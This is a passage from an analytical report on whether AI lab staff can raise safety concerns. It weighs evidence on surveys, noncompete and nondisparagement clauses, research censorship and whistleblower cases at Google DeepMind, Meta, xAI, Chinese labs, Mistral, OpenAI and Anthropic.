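The simplest way to learn whether people feel able to speak up is to ask them. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It cites no such survey for any of the nine companies, and no lab appears to have published one. The closest thing in the safety frameworks is a remark in xAI's, reported by Stelling and colleagues, that the company may survey its employees, but about their expectations for the future of AI.

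Even a lab that reached 70% could have a serious problem in one team. Suppose a company of 4,000 people has a safety team of 100. If 72% of the other employees agree with the statement but only 20% of the safety team do, the company still passes with an overall score of 71%. This is a realistic concern because Edmondson found that openness varies from one small group to the next. A lab should therefore publish results by team, at least for teams large enough to protect people's anonymity.

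The statement also covers only fear. Almost all staff in a bureaucratic lab might agree with it, because such a lab ignores messengers rather than punishing them. DORA's questionnaire for software teams, which also covers whether people actively seek information, would detect more of this neglect. A lab could add a question asking staff who had reported a problem in the past year whether anyone had told them what the company did about it.

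## Silence: labs from which little dissent is heard

Without such surveys, outsiders can only guess why some labs are quiet. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. Much less has come from inside Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and almost nothing from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. There are at least six possible reasons for silence, and each would leave different traces:

| Reason for silence | What an outsider would expect to see |
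|---|---|
| Few problems | Few failures, even among those that users or other outsiders discover |
| Internal channels that work | Staff who can name something the lab changed after they raised it |
| Legal restraint | Restrictive contracts, and criticism once they expire |
| Fear | Anonymous leaks, and critics whom the lab has punished |
| Little press interest | Few reports about the lab's staff on any subject |
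| Staff who never expected safety to come first | Leavers who complain about pay, strategy or products |

### Google DeepMind

Many people have left Google DeepMind and could criticise it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that the lab gained about two researchers or engineers for each one it lost in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 12 in the spring of 2023. A quarter of those who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Current and former staff blamed the departures on rivals' pay and shares, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. None of these complaints was about managers ignoring a warning.

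Contracts delay some employees' moves to competitors. In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director now at Microsoft, wrote on X that staff were asking him every week how to get round their notice periods and noncompete clauses. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, former employees said that six-month clauses were common and that senior researchers had one-year terms. Google called its rules standard market practice. TechSpot adds that some staff spend the time on "garden leave" at full pay. It also says that British law allows such clauses if they reasonably protect a business, while California bans them.

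A noncompete clause restricts where people work, but it can also delay criticism if they spend the term on garden leave. They are still employees during that time, with an employee's duty of confidentiality, and a year later few journalists will care about a dispute over an old model. The clauses could help explain why criticism comes late, but they are a weaker explanation for why it never comes. People who left in 2024 have long been free of a one-year term, and few have complained publicly about how the lab treats bad news.

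Google DeepMind's review of research papers probably holds back more, since papers are how researchers normally publish bad news. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the lab had made it harder to publish work that made Gemini look bad. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Such complaints predate the merger that created the lab. Dave and Dastin reported in December 2020 that Margaret Mitchell of Google's AI ethics team feared "a serious problem of censorship".

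The fullest account of dissent inside the lab comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who left after Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes how he tried to change Google's course from inside:

- He emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud to object to Google's work for immigration enforcement. None of them replied.
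- Senior managers told him that Google would not sign an unrestricted military deal. He wrote a memo explaining why it probably would, and failed to persuade them.
- He drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate them. One sent him to subordinates, who liked the draft but said an answer would take months. His last request for a decision got no reply.
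- He learned of the deal late at night from a group chat. Google never announced it internally.

This is neglect in Westrum's sense, and it shows how neglect can look to employees. Turner reports no punishment. He criticised the deal under his own name in a staff discussion channel, where one message drew more than 125 hearts. But he avoided journalists while he worked there because he wanted to change the company from inside, so the public heard little from one of the lab's most active dissenters until he had left. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director who worked on Android.

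Turner warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He also cites contrary evidence, a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. His dispute was about a contract, so it may be weak evidence of how managers treat a failed safety test.

The contract was also Google's, and staff at a subsidiary can get a message to the top of their lab and still be several steps from the people who decide. That distance may be growing. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had slowly moved reporting lines away from Hassabis. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to headquarters and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

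On this evidence, Google DeepMind's staff mostly keep their dissent inside the company, and its review of papers stops them from publishing some of what they otherwise would. Staff are unlikely to be generally terrified, given how openly Turner and his colleagues argued. But Turner's account also counts against the idea that the lab is quiet because its internal channels work, since he tried nearly all of them and seldom got an answer.

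### Meta and "Careless People"

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in 2017. She accepted a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause and, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, a payment of $780,000. In March 2025 she published "Careless People", a memoir that accuses Mark Zuckerberg and other executives of cruel behaviour and describes efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

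An emergency arbitrator ruled for Meta on 12 March, after a hearing she did not attend. PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000-per-speech gag on its own whistleblower* cites her complaint that Meta had sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years. The interim order, as The Washington Times (2025) described it, bars her from:

- making disparaging comments about Meta or its employees, whether or not she thinks they are true
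- promoting the book
- letting publication and distribution continue, so far as she can stop them

The order did not require anything of the publisher, Macmillan, which had argued that the agreement did not bind it (Insurance Journal, 2025). So the book stayed on sale while its author could not talk about it.

The arbitrator found that Meta would probably succeed in showing a breach of contract. A clause that forbids true criticism as well as false can be enforced without deciding whether the book's criticism is true. Meta's spokesman nevertheless said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published (Fortune, 2025).

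Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach, so 16 breaches would cost Wynn-Williams more than her severance payment. In June 2026 she sued to overturn the order. *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) reports her claim that Meta sent people to photograph her at public events. She also says Meta objected when she sat silently on a festival panel, because the other speakers were critics of the company. Meta replied that she was using the courts to sell a book "riddled with false claims". Her lawyers argue in the *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) that the order violates the constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge heard the arguments in August, and no ruling has been reported.

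She never worked in Meta's AI division and left years before the current race, so her allegations don't show how managers there treat a researcher with bad news. The enforcement is more relevant, because Meta's AI researchers can read about it too. DiFeliciantonio (2024) reported that more than 7,000 people had to sign similar confidentiality and nondisparagement terms in 2022 to get severance pay from Meta, and that a labour judge had found the terms unlawful. Arbitration keeps other disputes out of public view. In 2025 a judge sent another former employee's retaliation claim to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025).

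Legal restraint is therefore the best-supported reason for Meta's relative quiet, probably together with the fear that visible enforcement creates. But the restraint is not complete. In August 2026 a judge refused a request by Meta that would have kept a whistleblower from testifying in a trial about social media addiction, calling it a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness" (Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*). Meta's AI staff may also dissent less because they expected less of the company. Someone who joins a social media company to build AI is less likely to feel betrayed when products come first than someone who joined a non-profit founded to benefit humanity.

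### xAI

Most of the founders who have left xAI spoke kindly of it when they left. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, said he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research, an idea he credited to a dinner with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. He did not accuse xAI of neglecting safety. Greg Yang stepped back because of Lyme disease. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people who worked on safety at xAI had announced within a few weeks that they were leaving. None gave a reason.

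The harsher statements, such as the "dead org" remark to The Verge, are anonymous. The staff who leaked xAI's plan to record employees' faces were also anonymous. The consent forms gave the company "perpetual" rights to the recordings. The Future of Life Institute found no public response from xAI or Elon Musk.

A lack of problems cannot explain the silence at xAI, because users kept finding serious ones in Grok. A lack of press attention is also unlikely, since journalists follow anything Musk owns. Fear among staff would fit the anonymity of the complaints and the case of the engineer who said he had to choose between deleting a post and losing his job. But xAI may also have employed few people who would complain or resign in protest. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and in May 2024 xAI quietly gave up its legal status as a company with a duty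 to benefit society. The evidence favours these last two explanations over the others but does not show which is correct.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute reports no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputed contracts or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The lack of a record means something different in China, where DeepSeek and Z.ai are based, than in France, where Mistral is based.

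China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, according to the Institute, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the Institute's survey. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, so a Chinese engineer with a grievance would have trouble getting a newspaper to publish it. The Information reported that year that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The aim was apparently to protect secrets, but employees without passports will also be more reluctant to talk to foreign journalists.

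Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. Its best-known case is a reason for caution about that promise. When the company dismissed the woman who had reported a sexual assault in 2021, it also dismissed ten colleagues who had spread her account internally. An executive who had resigned over the affair sued her for defamation. The case had nothing to do with AI, but any employee could see from it that passing on someone else's complaint could get them fired.

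Dissenters in China have no legal protection and hardly any free press to turn to, so silence from a Chinese lab is almost no evidence about its culture. Silence would be nearly as likely from a generative lab as from a pathological one.

Mistral's staff have much stronger legal protection than staff at Chinese labs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains that EU law has protected people who report breaches of it since a 2019 directive, and that the EU's AI Act adds protections for people working with AI companies. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, though its description mentions "users" and not staff. Legal restraint is therefore a weaker explanation for silence at Mistral than in China. Low expectations are a stronger one. The Institute judges that Mistral's leaders consistently play down extreme risks, and people who worry about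 such risks have little reason to apply. Mistral also attracts less press attention than OpenAI. Its staff may be quiet because they are content, but no public evidence shows that.

### A cease-and-desist letter

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with support from WIN (2025), a network of whistleblowing organisations. Five of the six companies it considered had published none, according to the campaigners' post *Call on AI Companies*. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, later told Transformer that one AI company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI had contacted the company and campaigned among its employees, and says it offered help before and after the launch. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

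Having lawyers write to people who ask to see a whistleblowing policy is a bad sign, though the company may have objected to how AIWI had approached its staff. The larger problem is that nobody can tell which lab sent the letter. Even if it was one of the five that published nothing, a reader with no other information should give each of them a 20% chance, and not attribute the letter to whichever lab they already distrust.

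### Why counting complaints can rank labs in the wrong order

The number of public critics a lab produces depends partly on how many safety-minded people it hires. Suppose two labs have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 300 people care enough about safety to object if a manager buries a warning. Only 5% of them ever see this happen, and 40% of those feel free to say so publicly, which makes six critics. The second lab has only 20 such people. Half of them see a manager bury a warning, but only 10% of those feel free to say so publicly, which makes one critic. Anyone who ranked the labs by their number of critics would prefer the second, even though its safety-minded staff are ten times as likely to see a warning buried.

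Inviting scrutiny has the same effect, because labs that give outsiders no access avoid unfavourable findings. METR criticised Anthropic's monitoring after Anthropic showed it unpublished examples, and much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's mistakes before the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's own report.

Selection affects which complaints people hear, but it does not make a specific complaint false, so defenders of OpenAI would be wrong to use it to dismiss one. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that managers at a generative lab hide a failed test, and a 20% chance at a pathological one. If the chance of exposure is the same for both types, a public case favours "pathological" by 10 to 1, whether half of such cases become public or, because few staff would object, only 5% do. But silence is weaker evidence when exposure is less likely. A year without a public case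 favours "generative" by 1.1 to 1 if half of cases become public, and by only about 1.01 to 1 if 5% do.

So the specific evidence against OpenAI still counts. Its exit contracts threatened departing employees' vested equity, regardless of whom it hired. A former director, a former chief technology officer and several unnamed testers, in different years and jobs, have described misreported or rushed safety reviews. Recruitment does not easily explain why their accounts agree.

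Anthropic is a useful comparison for OpenAI because it also recruits people who worry about AI. OpenAI may have more public critics because it has higher turnover. According to Zeki figures reported by Nolan, OpenAI gained 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in 2025, while Anthropic gained 22. If they had hired equal numbers, OpenAI would have lost nearly four times as many, enough to explain why seven of the best-known resignation statements came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The content of the complaints distinguishes the two labs better than the number does, since neither Mrinank Sharma nor Jacob Coxon, the two who left Anthropic, described a particular warning that managers had ignored. Too few insiders at xAI or DeepSeek have said anything specific to make the same comparison.
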